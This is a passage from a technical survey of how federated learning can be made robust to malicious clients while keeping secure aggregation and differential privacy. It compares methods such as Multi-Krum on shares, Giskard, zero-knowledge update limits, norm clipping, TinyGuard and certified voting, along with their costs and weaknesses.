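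The parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages. Multiplying shares produces a curve of higher degree, so the parties must communicate to reduce it to a line. Comparing two numbers takes many multiplications, so sorting requires a great deal of communication. Krum's squared distances need only subtraction and multiplication, so they are easier to compute than a median.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes BREA as having clients compute the distances on shares and send them to the server, which runs Multi-Krum. Plain Krum would defeat the purpose of secure aggregation because it outputs one client's update. The distances also leak information. In the example with A, B and C, the distances of 3, 2 and 5 and the total of 13 are enough to recover all three updates. With many parameters, the distances reveal far less, but they still show which clients have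 similar data.

Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, extend this approach to nearest-neighbour mixing, which makes robust rules work better when clients' data differ:

1. Clients split their updates into shares and check that the shares are consistent.
2. They compute shares of the distances, which the server uses to find each client's $n-f$ nearest updates.
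3. The server requests the sum of each such group in a way that hides from the clients which updates it wants. The clients first add a random vector that the server doesn't know, so the server receives only a disguised sum.
4. The server returns shares of the disguised sums, and the clients remove the random vector.
5. The clients compute distances between the mixed updates. The server applies Krum or Multi-Krum and retrieves the result.

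Krum is safer here because each mixed update combines $n-f$ clients. With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, the scheme can also keep updates private from up to five clients who pool what they know. However, all clients know the random vectors, so a single Byzantine client could give them to the server and undo the disguise. Egger and Bitar assume that no client colludes with the server, and they leave the proofs of their guarantees to an extended version.

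Each client sends data of order $dn^2$ per round, compared with $dn$ for BREA. For ten hospitals, that is on the order of 100 times an ordinary update. Egger and Bitar reduce $d$ itself by replacing the gradient with a zero-order estimate, which the client obtains by measuring its loss at slightly different models. For a random direction $v$ of length 1 and a small step $\mu$, it computes

$$d\,\frac{J_i(w+\mu v)-J_i(w-\mu v)}{2\mu},$$

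where $J_i$ is the client's loss. Everyone can generate the same directions from a shared seed, so the client sends only one number per direction.

On handwritten digits, 64 directions replaced 7,840 parameters. Five directions were enough to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, so each update shrank by a factor of 71 million. Over 20,000 training steps, this comes to 100,000 numbers per client, excluding the private protocol's overhead. A single full gradient is more than a thousand times larger.

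The table gives accuracy in per cent on the digits. Ten of the 40 clients are Byzantine, and the clients hold very different data. Each figure is the highest accuracy during training, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Small shifts | Reversed honest average | Reversed own gradients | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum (as in BREA) | 86.1 | 45.5 | 52.8 | 87.1 |
| Multi-Krum with mixing | 86.9 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 89.3 |
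| Krum with mixing | 86.9 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 89.7 |
| Multi-Krum with mixing, zero-order | 89.2 | 54.9 | 60.8 | 90.0 |

Mixing helped most against reversed gradients. The zero-order version did about as well as full gradients, except against the reversed honest average, where the gap was 5 points, or about one standard deviation between runs. It reduces traffic by changing how clients compute their updates, which is a bigger change to the learning algorithm than a new aggregation rule.

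### Finding a median by counting

Touat and colleagues compute the median through a series of yes-or-no questions instead of sorting. Their system, Giskard, has no central server and is designed to support up to a million participants.

Suppose four honest participants have the values 1, 2, 3 and 3, a fifth is Byzantine, and the search starts with the range from −8 to 8. Everyone first answers whether their value is at most 0. No honest participant says yes, so the yes count is at most 1. A median of 0 or less would require a count of at least 3, so the median must be positive. At least four participants say yes to "at most 4", which narrows the range to 0 to 4. Two honest participants say yes to "at most 2", so the Byzantine participant's answer decides whether the search continues between 0 and 2 or between 2 and 4. Whatever it answers from then on, the search ends between 2 and 3, up to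 rounding. Ten questions shrink the range by a factor of 1,024, and participants can answer for all parameters at once.

Each participant compares its own value with the public threshold, so the comparison needs no encryption and only the counting is done privately. Participants send shares of their answers to small, randomly chosen committees, which check that each answer $b$ is 0 or 1 by verifying that $b(1-b)=0$. A Byzantine participant can therefore change a count by at most one. The committees add up the answers and pass the subtotals up a tree to a final committee, which announces the next threshold. Giskard requires $f<n/4$ because each committee needs a large honest majority.

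The tree spreads the work, but the traffic is still heavy. By counting the messages in their protocol, Touat and colleagues calculated that with a million participants, 10% of them Byzantine, the busiest participant handles 1.99 terabytes to find the median of a single parameter with ten questions. At one gigabit per second, this takes over four hours. Traffic in their formula is proportional to $d$, so a keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters would need more than a million times as much per round.

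Giskard's advantage over a single committee doing all the work also depends on the number of attackers. It reduces the busiest participant's traffic by a factor of 722 when 1% of participants are Byzantine, but only by a factor of about 14 when 20% are. Touat and colleagues conclude that Giskard scales to large networks, and its traffic does grow slowly with $n$, but these figures make it impractical for training neural networks.

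The accuracy tests ran without encryption and used 100 participants, 25 of them Byzantine. Under reversed gradients, the model trained with the median reached 97% accuracy on digits when participants had similar data and 18% when their data differed greatly. With the trimmed mean, it reached 47% on the greatly differing data. Encryption doesn't remove the median's weakness with heterogeneous data.

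### Proving that an update is small

The server can instead keep computing a sum and limit what each client puts into it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a client prove a statement about its update to the server without revealing the update. In *RoFL* (2021), each client commits to an encrypted update and proves that the update is within the server's limit.

Suppose nine honest clients each send 1, one attacker sends a false value, and the limit is 2. The attacker can send −2 at worst, which lowers the average to 0.7. Without the limit, it could send −19 and reverse the average to −1. RoFL can limit either the largest parameter in an update or the length of the whole update. Limiting the length adds much more overhead, because the client must also commit to the square of every parameter and prove bounds on the squares.

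In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) report that each client needs less than 80 seconds of computation for a vector with 250,000 entries. If the time grows in proportion to the vector's length, the 1.4-million-parameter keyboard model would take about seven and a half minutes, while a whole round of its training took two or three minutes. A phone charging overnight could do this, but rounds would take several times as long.

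A Byzantine client may also disrupt the protocol, for example by sending inconsistent masks. *Armadillo* describes a system that always delivers the sum of the valid updates and reduces the number of exchanges from logarithmic in the number of clients to constant. *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (2022) replaces the proofs with several servers that hold shares of each update and jointly check its length. An accepted client can then move the sum by no more than the limit, except with a small probability of error. Clients must trust the servers not to pool their shares.

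Limits on update length work well against large updates but don't verify that a client trained honestly. An attacker can still send an update of the maximum allowed length in a harmful direction, and the small shifts that Baruch and colleagues designed would easily fall within the limit. How much this matters depends on the number of attackers. Norm clipping, which limits influence in much the same way, was a sufficient defense in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests when few clients were compromised.

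Other systems check more than length. *EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any test the server could apply to a single update. With 100 clients, 10% of them sending poisoned updates, it trained a digit-recognition model to the same accuracy as without an attack, taking 2.4 seconds per round. In *ByzSFL* (2025), clients compute their own aggregation weights and prove they did so correctly. This suits FLTrust, where each weight depends only on the client's update and the server's, but it is much harder for Krum, where each score depends on other clients' hidden updates.

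### Averages of small groups

The server can also run ordinary secure aggregation separately for small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. Zhu and colleagues suggest doing this with their spectral filters, using groups the server draws at random, as in bucketing.

Larger groups give more privacy but less robustness, because one attacker can spoil its whole group's average. If 300 phones form 30 groups of ten, 15 attackers (5% of the phones) can spoil half of the averages if each is in a different group. If 10% of phones are Byzantine, a random group of ten contains no attacker with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so most averages in a typical round include an attacker. Groups of three would leave 73% of the averages free of attackers, but each average would reveal much more about its members.

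Zhu and colleagues assume that the server and clients don't collude. If they did, attackers could tell the server their own updates, and the server could subtract those from the group total. With nine attackers in a group of ten, the server would learn the tenth client's exact update.

Group averaging provides a robust rule with little overhead, if the operator expects few attackers and can accept that the server sees averages of ten phones. Among 300 phones, 44,850 pairs might need to share a mask, but only 1,350 of those pairs fall within groups of ten. The phones can use existing secure-aggregation software, and the server needs new code only for the last step.

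### The geometric median through repeated sums

RFA, which computes the geometric median, also works with ordinary secure sums. In each Weiszfeld step, the server sends its current estimate $v$ to the clients. Each client weights its update $u_i$ by $1/\|u_i-v\|$, then submits the weighted update to one secure sum and the weight to another. The server divides the total of the weighted updates by the total of the weights to get the next estimate. Each step therefore adds one exchange with the clients.

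The server can't check the weights, which is a serious gap in the method. Suppose $v=0$, nine honest clients have updates of 1, and the attacker's update is −19. The correct weights are 1 for the honest clients and 1/19 for the attacker, and the next estimate is 0.88. If the attacker claims a weight of 1 instead, the estimate is −1, the same as under plain averaging. RFA with masks therefore protects against poisoned data on unmodified phones but not against clients that can send anything. To close the gap, clients would have to prove that their weights are correct, with the kind of proof ByzSFL uses. Touat and colleagues also list the geometric median among the rules whose inputs they can't check efficiently.

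### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, like the one in Meta's Papaya system, can run any robust rule. Clients encrypt their updates so that only the program in the enclave can read them, and the program releases only the result. Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing*, mention robust aggregation methods tailored to one such technology, Intel SGX, and describe the overhead of encrypted computation and multi-party computation as often prohibitive.

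Inside an enclave, the rule runs as ordinary code, so it needs about as much computation and memory as on an unprotected server. Clients have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program, whereas masking relies mainly on mathematics. The 2016 masking protocol still involves some trust, because the server relays the keys that clients use to agree on masks and could substitute its own. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest trusted hardware as one way to protect that step.

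### What each method changes

| Method | Learning algorithm | Secure-aggregation protocol | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of a limit (*RoFL*, ACORN) | FedAvg with a limit on updates | Extended with proofs | The total and whether each proof is valid |
| Group averages | Robust rule replaces the mean | Same, run once per group | Each group's average |
| Geometric median by secure sums | Robust rule replaces the mean | Same, run once per step | The totals at each step |
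| Multi-Krum on shares (BREA) | Robust rule replaces the mean | Replaced | Distances between updates and the final sum |
| Mixing on shares, zero-order | Robust rule and a new way to compute updates | Replaced | Distances between updates, distances between mixtures, and the result |
| Giskard | Median replaces the mean | Replaced | No server, but participants learn noisy counts |
| Enclave | Any robust rule | Replaced by hardware | The result |

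Only the proofs leave averaging in place, but they still affect training slightly because honest clients must shorten any update that exceeds the limit. The objection that robust rules force engineers to rebuild a system is strongest for multi-party computation, where both the learning algorithm and the protocol change, and weak for group averaging.

### Noise for differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides updates from the server, but the trained model can still reveal information about the data behind it. A training procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if changing one record can raise the probability of any set of outcomes to at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its previous value plus $\delta$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an $\varepsilon$ of 10 allows 22,000.

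To achieve differential privacy, engineers limit how much any one record can affect the result and add random noise. If clients trust the server, or if the noise is added after a secure sum, it only has to hide a record within the total. If the server sees individual updates and clients don't trust it, each client has to add enough noise to protect its own update.

This local noise makes honest updates differ more, so malicious updates are harder to distinguish from them. Suppose the honest values for one parameter have a standard deviation of 1 and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. With many clients, a fifth of them Byzantine, the attackers could shift the median by 0.32 without the noise and by about 1.0 with it.

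Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, reports a small experiment on synthetic banking data with 20 clients, five of which reverse their updates. The trimmed mean reached 76.7% accuracy without noise and 65.1% with it, while undefended averaging reached 67.7%. About 70% of the examples belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would have done better than the noisy trimmed mean. Privacy was also weaker than the paper's formula implies, because the formula assumes each client takes part in one round out of 20, but all clients took part in every round.

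Momentum can average out local noise, but it can't remove the problem, because the server receives more updates from each client over a longer run and each update then needs more noise to protect a record. The required noise variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which cancels the benefit of averaging over more rounds.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out the resulting limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, any algorithm that protects each client's records from the server and withstands $f$ Byzantine clients can have an excess loss of at least

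$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n s^2} \;+\; \frac fn\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 s^2} \;+\; \frac fn\,G^2 .$$

The first term comes from privacy alone, the last from robustness alone, and the middle term is added when both are required. $G^2$ measures how much clients' data differ. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the first two terms, and doubling $s$, the number of records per client, cuts them to a quarter.

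The middle term is $f/d$ times the first, so it seems negligible for a model with many parameters, but Allouah and colleagues match the limit only with a rule called SMEA. SMEA examines every group of $n-f$ updates and averages the group whose greatest variance in any direction is smallest. With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, there are 4,845 groups, and the number grows very quickly with more clients. For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, their upper bound has an extra factor of $d$ in the middle term. With four attackers, that term could be four times the error from privacy alone.

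The lower bound holds for estimating an average under very strict privacy. With 20 clients and 1,000 records each, the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ below about 0.015, far stricter than in most experiments. It also assumes a curious server. Allouah and colleagues cite other work showing that privacy and robustness help each other when the server is trustworthy, so much of the conflict between them comes from having to add noise before aggregation.

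Giskard adds its noise to the counts afterwards. Touat and colleagues compared this with local noise on handwritten characters, using 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine. Under reversed gradients at $\varepsilon=100$, Giskard's method reached 63.1% accuracy, while local noise gave 10% with the median and 16% with a stronger filter. Such a large $\varepsilon$ guarantees almost no privacy, but Giskard's method also did far better at $\varepsilon=10$ when attackers reversed their own gradients.

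Each answer can change a count by at most one, but a run of $T$ rounds with ten questions for each of $d$ parameters produces $10Td$ counts, and the standard deviation of the noise on each count grows with the square root of that number. For a model with 1.4 million parameters, 500 rounds and an $\varepsilon$ of about 8, the standard deviation is roughly 59,000. With a million participants, that is 6% of the total and shifts the median only a little. With 11,850 participants, it would be five times the total, and the counts would be useless.

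## Defences that leave the learning algorithm in place

Robust rules conflict with masks and privacy noise mainly because they replace the sum. Other defences keep FedAvg and add a safeguard, such as a limit on each update, a filter before the average, a vote among several models, or a check on who may take part. One test of whether such a defence leaves the algorithm unchanged is whether the system computes the same model as FedAvg when nobody attacks.

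A defence that uses only the updates cannot pass this test for every possible set of honest updates and still protect against attackers. Suppose nine clients send 1 and one sends −19. If an honest client could have sent −19, the defence must return FedAvg's answer of −1. It must return the same answer when the −19 comes from an attacker, because the updates are identical. A defence that always passes is therefore equivalent to FedAvg. To do better, a defence must assume something about honest updates, for instance that they are short, or use other information, such as evidence that a phone is genuine.

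In practice it is easier to compare accuracy than to check that two models are identical. Shejwalkar and colleagues give these figures for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mean (FedAvg) | 86.6 |
| Norm clipping | 86.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 |
| Median | 84.2 |
| Vote among many models | 74.2 |

The trimmed mean replaces the average and lost no accuracy here, but it lost 17 points when Chen and colleagues trimmed a quarter of the values at each end and clients had very different data. The vote trains every model with unmodified FedAvg and lost 12 points. An operator therefore can't tell how much accuracy a defence will lose from whether it changes the aggregation rule.

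### Norm clipping

In norm clipping, the server sets a limit $M$ on the length of an update and shortens any longer update to that length before averaging:

$$u=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\,\min\left(1,\frac{M}{\|u_i\|}\right).$$

If the server limits each of the $n$ client updates to length $M$ before averaging them, each client contributes a vector of length at most $M/n$ to the average, and $f$ attackers together contribute at most $fM/n$. With 300 clients and a limit of 3, one attacker contributes at most 0.01, whatever it sends. These bounds hold only if all clients have equal weight. A server that weights clients by example counts has to cap the counts as well.

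*FedGraM* (2025) classifies norm clipping as a variation of FedAvg and notes that operators either fix the limit $M$ before training or estimate it during training. If no honest update is longer than $M$, the result is exactly the same as with FedAvg. The server can clip each update on arrival and add it to a running total, so it needs almost no extra memory or computation. But it has to see the updates, and *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) points out that clipping in this form gives clients no privacy. Under secure aggregation, clients have to clip their own updates and prove that they did.

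Norm clipping has no finite robustness coefficient, because it limits only the absolute size of the damage, which doesn't shrink when honest clients agree. The honest average gets shorter as training converges, and attackers can cancel it once its length falls below $fM/(n-f)$, where $M$ is the clipping limit. This threshold is 1% of $M$ for three attackers among 300 phones and 11% for one corrupt hospital among ten, so clipping suits phone systems much better than small consortia.

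A fixed limit also becomes less strict during training. *SparseFed* (2021) observes that honest updates shrink as the learning rate falls, while an attacker can keep sending updates of the maximum length. If honest updates shrink from a length of 2 to 0.2, a limit of 3 goes from 1.5 times their length to 15 times. The paper therefore lowers the limit in step with the learning rate.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping against an attacker who knows the limit. The data were about 100 images of handwritten digits from each of 3,383 people, and the server sampled 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. Unlike in some earlier studies, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which helps undo the attack.

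Sun and colleagues tested clipping, which limits the norm of each update, against one attacker who took part in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 didn't stop it. Adding a small amount of random noise after clipping at 5 weakened the backdoor, again with little loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues offer no method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise, so an operator would have to find a fairly narrow range by experiment. The honest clients most likely to exceed the limit are those with unusual data.

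*Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023) reports that clipping works less well against backdoors triggered by a small added pattern, because training on such a pattern lengthens an update less than training on false labels does.

### TinyGuard

TinyGuard, the filter published in February 2026, removes clients whose updates have unusual statistics. It looks at an update's length, each layer's share of that length, the mean, variance and skewness of the update's entries, the share of entries that are almost zero, and the share of the total size that lies in the largest entries.

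Mahdavi and colleagues tested it with 50 clients, a fifth of them Byzantine. The table shows average accuracy in per cent under four attacks: random noise, reversed updates, updates multiplied by five, and false labels. The averages are recalculated from the paper's results for each attack, because some of its own averages don't match them. In the last row, clients trained and sent only small matrices added to the model, equal to about 1% of its 22 million parameters.

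| Task and model | TinyGuard | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional network | 96.7 | 95.9 | 75.9 |
| Clothing, convolutional network | 78.9 | 78.3 | 44.6 |
| Digits, small transformer | 75.0 | 77.1 | 73.4 |
| Clothing, small transformer | 73.7 | 74.5 | 72.8 |
| Clothing, larger transformer | 69.9 | 70.4 | 63.5 |

TinyGuard and the trimmed mean are about equally accurate, so the main reasons to choose TinyGuard are its speed and its behaviour without an attack. Computing the statistics takes time of order $nd$, the same order as adding up the updates. Mahdavi and colleagues say that TinyGuard almost halved total training time compared with established defences, but that times were similar in some tests on the small network.

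The TinyGuard paper claims that TinyGuard matches FedAvg when there are no attackers, but its accuracy tables include no run without them. Its detection figures give some reason to doubt the claim, because only about 80% of the clients that TinyGuard removed were Byzantine. That figure doesn't show how many attackers TinyGuard missed, but if it caught all ten among the 50 clients, it also removed two or three honest clients per round.

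Removing honest clients matters most when their data differ. In separate tests on digits, accuracy under reversed updates fell from 67.8% to 30.6% as the clients' data became more different. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning from such data. They may be right, but without a FedAvg run on the same data with no attackers, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the filter.

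Mahdavi and colleagues also tested the filter against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker searched for an update with the same length and nearly the same statistics as an honest one, but pointing in a harmful direction. When the search gave little weight to the statistics, the cosine between the update and the harmful direction reached 0.33, but they say the filter could still detect the update. Giving the statistics more weight lowered the cosine to about 0.07. They conclude that an update can't be both harmful and undetected.

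A failed search doesn't prove this, and a simple example contradicts it. All of TinyGuard's statistics stay the same if an attacker rearranges the entries within a layer. Suppose the honest update for a layer is (3, −1, 1, −3). Its negation, (−3, 1, −1, 3), contains the same four numbers in a different order, so TinyGuard can't distinguish them. Real layers are not perfectly symmetric around zero, but where the entries are roughly symmetric, an attacker can nearly negate an honest update by reordering it. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal bounds against such attackers and did not test backdoors.

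### Filtering only after an alarm

Han and colleagues try to avoid needless removals by running a filter only when they suspect an attack. In their method, clients send whole models, and each round has two stages:

1. The server compares each client's model with the one it accepted from that client in the previous round, and with the previous global model. If the cosine of the angle between any pair is below a threshold, it raises an alarm.
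2. After an alarm, the server measures how far each client's model is from the previous global model. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances and removes every client whose distance exceeds $\mu+\lambda\sigma$.

If there is no alarm, the server averages all the models, exactly as in FedAvg. In tests with ten clients, four of them malicious, the alarm was right in at least 93% of rounds with a threshold of 0.5. This design comes closer to passing the no-attack test than a filter that runs in every round, but it doesn't pass completely, because the filter always runs in the first round and false alarms can trigger it later.

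A false alarm is expensive at the usual setting, $\lambda=0.5$. If honest distances follow a normal distribution, the server removes about 31% of honest clients, or three out of ten. Han and colleagues prove an upper limit on this share,

$$\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2},$$

but at $\lambda=0.5$ the limit is 70%. They chose such a low cutoff because it worked best when 40% of clients were malicious. The reason is probably that attackers raise the standard deviation as well as the mean. If four of ten clients send the same very distant model, they lie only $1.16\sigma$ above the mean, however far away they are, so a cutoff of $2\sigma$ would never remove them.

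Two attackers can exploit this even at $\lambda=0.5$. Suppose eight honest models are at distance 1 from the previous global model, and the attackers' models are at distances 1,000,000 and 200,000. The mean distance is about 120,000 and the cutoff about 278,000, so the server removes the first attacker's model and keeps the second's. The average of the remaining nine models then moves by about 22,000, and larger distances would move it further. A decoy like the first attacker's model also defeats the simple distance rule that Krum replaced.

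Han and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the defence. They argue that the second stage would resist adaptive attackers anyway, because attackers can't see other clients' models. However, the decoy attack doesn't require seeing them. Clipping the models, which they suggest as one protection against adaptive attacks, would limit the damage from a decoy.

The method also lets clients check the server. The server produces a zero-knowledge proof that it ran both stages correctly, without revealing anyone's model. Generating the proof on a 16-core machine took 33 seconds for a small convolutional network and 100 seconds for a larger one. The proof is 128 bytes long, and a client can verify it in three milliseconds. A hospital could use it to check that the server had not excluded its model arbitrarily, a risk that the usual threat model omits because it assumes an honest server.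 The proof doesn't show that the removed clients were malicious.

The server examines only the second-to-last layer of each model to keep the proofs this fast. An attacker who knows this could train that layer honestly and change the others. The server also has to store a layer from each client between rounds. This is easy with ten hospitals, but the stored layers are of little use when the clients are phones that seldom return. For phones, Han and colleagues suggest comparing each submission only with the previous global model.

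### A filter is also an aggregation rule

Both filters are themselves aggregation rules with a threshold, so the general lower limit on the robustness coefficient applies to them too.

The trimmed mean at least has a proven upper bound on its error, while neither of these filters does. Filtering can come with guarantees, as it does for Multi-Krum and the spectral filters, which also discard whole updates. The problem here is that a test against attackers who don't know the threshold gives little evidence of how a filter performs against attackers who do.

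How much the lack of a guarantee matters depends on what the operator wants to stop. A crude threshold will usually catch the enormous updates produced by a software fault, because the fault doesn't adapt to the filter. Against a capable attacker, who can study the filter, the lack of a guarantee is a serious drawback, even if the defence is described as an addition to FedAvg.

### Votes among many models

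*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) describes a method that has a worst-case guarantee and can use FedAvg unchanged. The server draws many random groups of $k$ clients and trains a separate model on each group. To make a prediction, it runs all the models and takes a majority vote. *FLCert* (2022) adds a simpler version in which the server assigns each client to exactly one group by a fixed calculation on the client's user ID.

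Suppose 30 people's phones are split into 15 pairs, and each pair trains a model to recognise what a person is doing. For one recording, 11 models predict walking and four predict standing, so the majority vote is walking. A malicious phone can corrupt only its own pair's model. Three malicious phones can therefore switch at most three votes from walking to standing, and walking would still win by eight to seven. Four could change the result, because standing would then win by eight to seven.

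In general, if the winning label has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, the prediction withstands

$$m^\star=\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

malicious clients, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The proof requires fixed random seeds, so that a group without attackers always trains exactly the same model.

This certificate covers any attack, including backdoors, and applies to the model's predictions, which the theorems for robust rules don't address directly. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test examples for which the vote's result is correct and can't be changed by a given number of malicious clients. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 500 models each trained on a random group of ten clients, certified accuracy on handwritten digits was 88%. A single FedAvg model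 has a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious client.

With random groups, one malicious client can affect several models. If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious, about 18% of all possible groups of ten include at least one of them. Each affected model can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, so a prediction is safe only if the winner leads by more than about 37 percentage points.

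Random groups also multiply the training work. Five hundred groups of ten have 5,000 places, so each of the 1,000 clients helps train five models on average. If the groups don't overlap, each client helps train only one, and *FLCert* calculates that a client's work can then match that of ordinary training. For example, if a server trains a single model for 1,000 rounds and samples a tenth of the clients each round, each client takes part in about 100 rounds. A client does the same work in a group that trains for 100 rounds with every member taking part.

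Making predictions takes much more storage and computation. The keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters takes 5.6 megabytes, so 500 models of that size would take 2.8 gigabytes on every phone, and the phone would have to run all of them for each suggestion. A server that classifies medical scans could handle this load, but ten hospitals can't form many groups. Five groups of two could withstand at most two corrupt hospitals, and only for predictions on which all five models agree. With ten groups of one, each hospital would be training alone.

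Each model also learns from only a fraction of the data, which probably explains most of the 12-point loss on CIFAR-10. Splitting clients into more groups lets the method withstand more attackers, but each model then has fewer clients and becomes less accurate. The method fails the no-attack test by a wide margin, though engineers could reuse their training code unchanged.

### Controls outside training

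The certificate holds only up to a limited number of malicious clients, so it offers little protection if an attacker can register as many as it likes. Controls on who can take part address this directly. If they exclude no honest clients, training is exactly FedAvg.

The simplest control is authentication, in which the server accepts updates only from registered clients. This works well for hospitals, which can exchange cryptographic keys when they sign their contract. It doesn't help if someone takes over a hospital's server along with its key.

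An account alone proves little, so an operator can also require phones to provide device attestation, which is evidence from the hardware or operating system that the device is genuine and its software unmodified. Shejwalkar and colleagues list Android's SafetyNet service among the checks that someone running a network of compromised phones would have to evade. Working attestation prevents clients from sending arbitrary vectors, so an attacker can only poison the training data. But it may also exclude honest people with old or altered phones, in which case the model learns less about them.

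An operator can also limit how many new accounts take part. If new accounts may fill at most ten of the 300 places in a round, an attacker who registers a million of them today gets at most 3.3% of the places. This only delays the attacker, because the fake accounts will eventually count as old. The limit also gives honest new users less influence.

To defend against data poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend capping the number of examples each client may use. They call this highly effective, although their results for plain averaging varied between datasets. The client software can enforce the cap, since an attacker who controls only the data can't change that software. Honest clients with more data than the cap allows lose some influence, so the model may differ slightly from FedAvg's.

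Finally, the server can reject a bad model and return to an earlier one. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes BaFFLe, in which randomly chosen clients test each new global model on their own data. They compare its error rate for each class with the rates of earlier accepted models and report large changes, and the server uses these reports to decide whether to accept the model. The check needs only the combined model, so it can work with secure aggregation. It requires an extra exchange with clients in every round, and some of the testing clients may be malicious. The testing clients may also miss a backdoor if none of them has the kind of image it affects.

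Rolling back adds few training rounds when attacks are rare. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and the server samples 300 per round, it would rarely have to reject a round because of an attacker. With 5,000 phones per round, training would need about 64% more rounds. In a consortium with a corrupt member, every round includes the attacker, so a server that rejected all such rounds would never finish training. The consortium would have to find and exclude that member, but it can't tell from a rejected model which client spoiled it.
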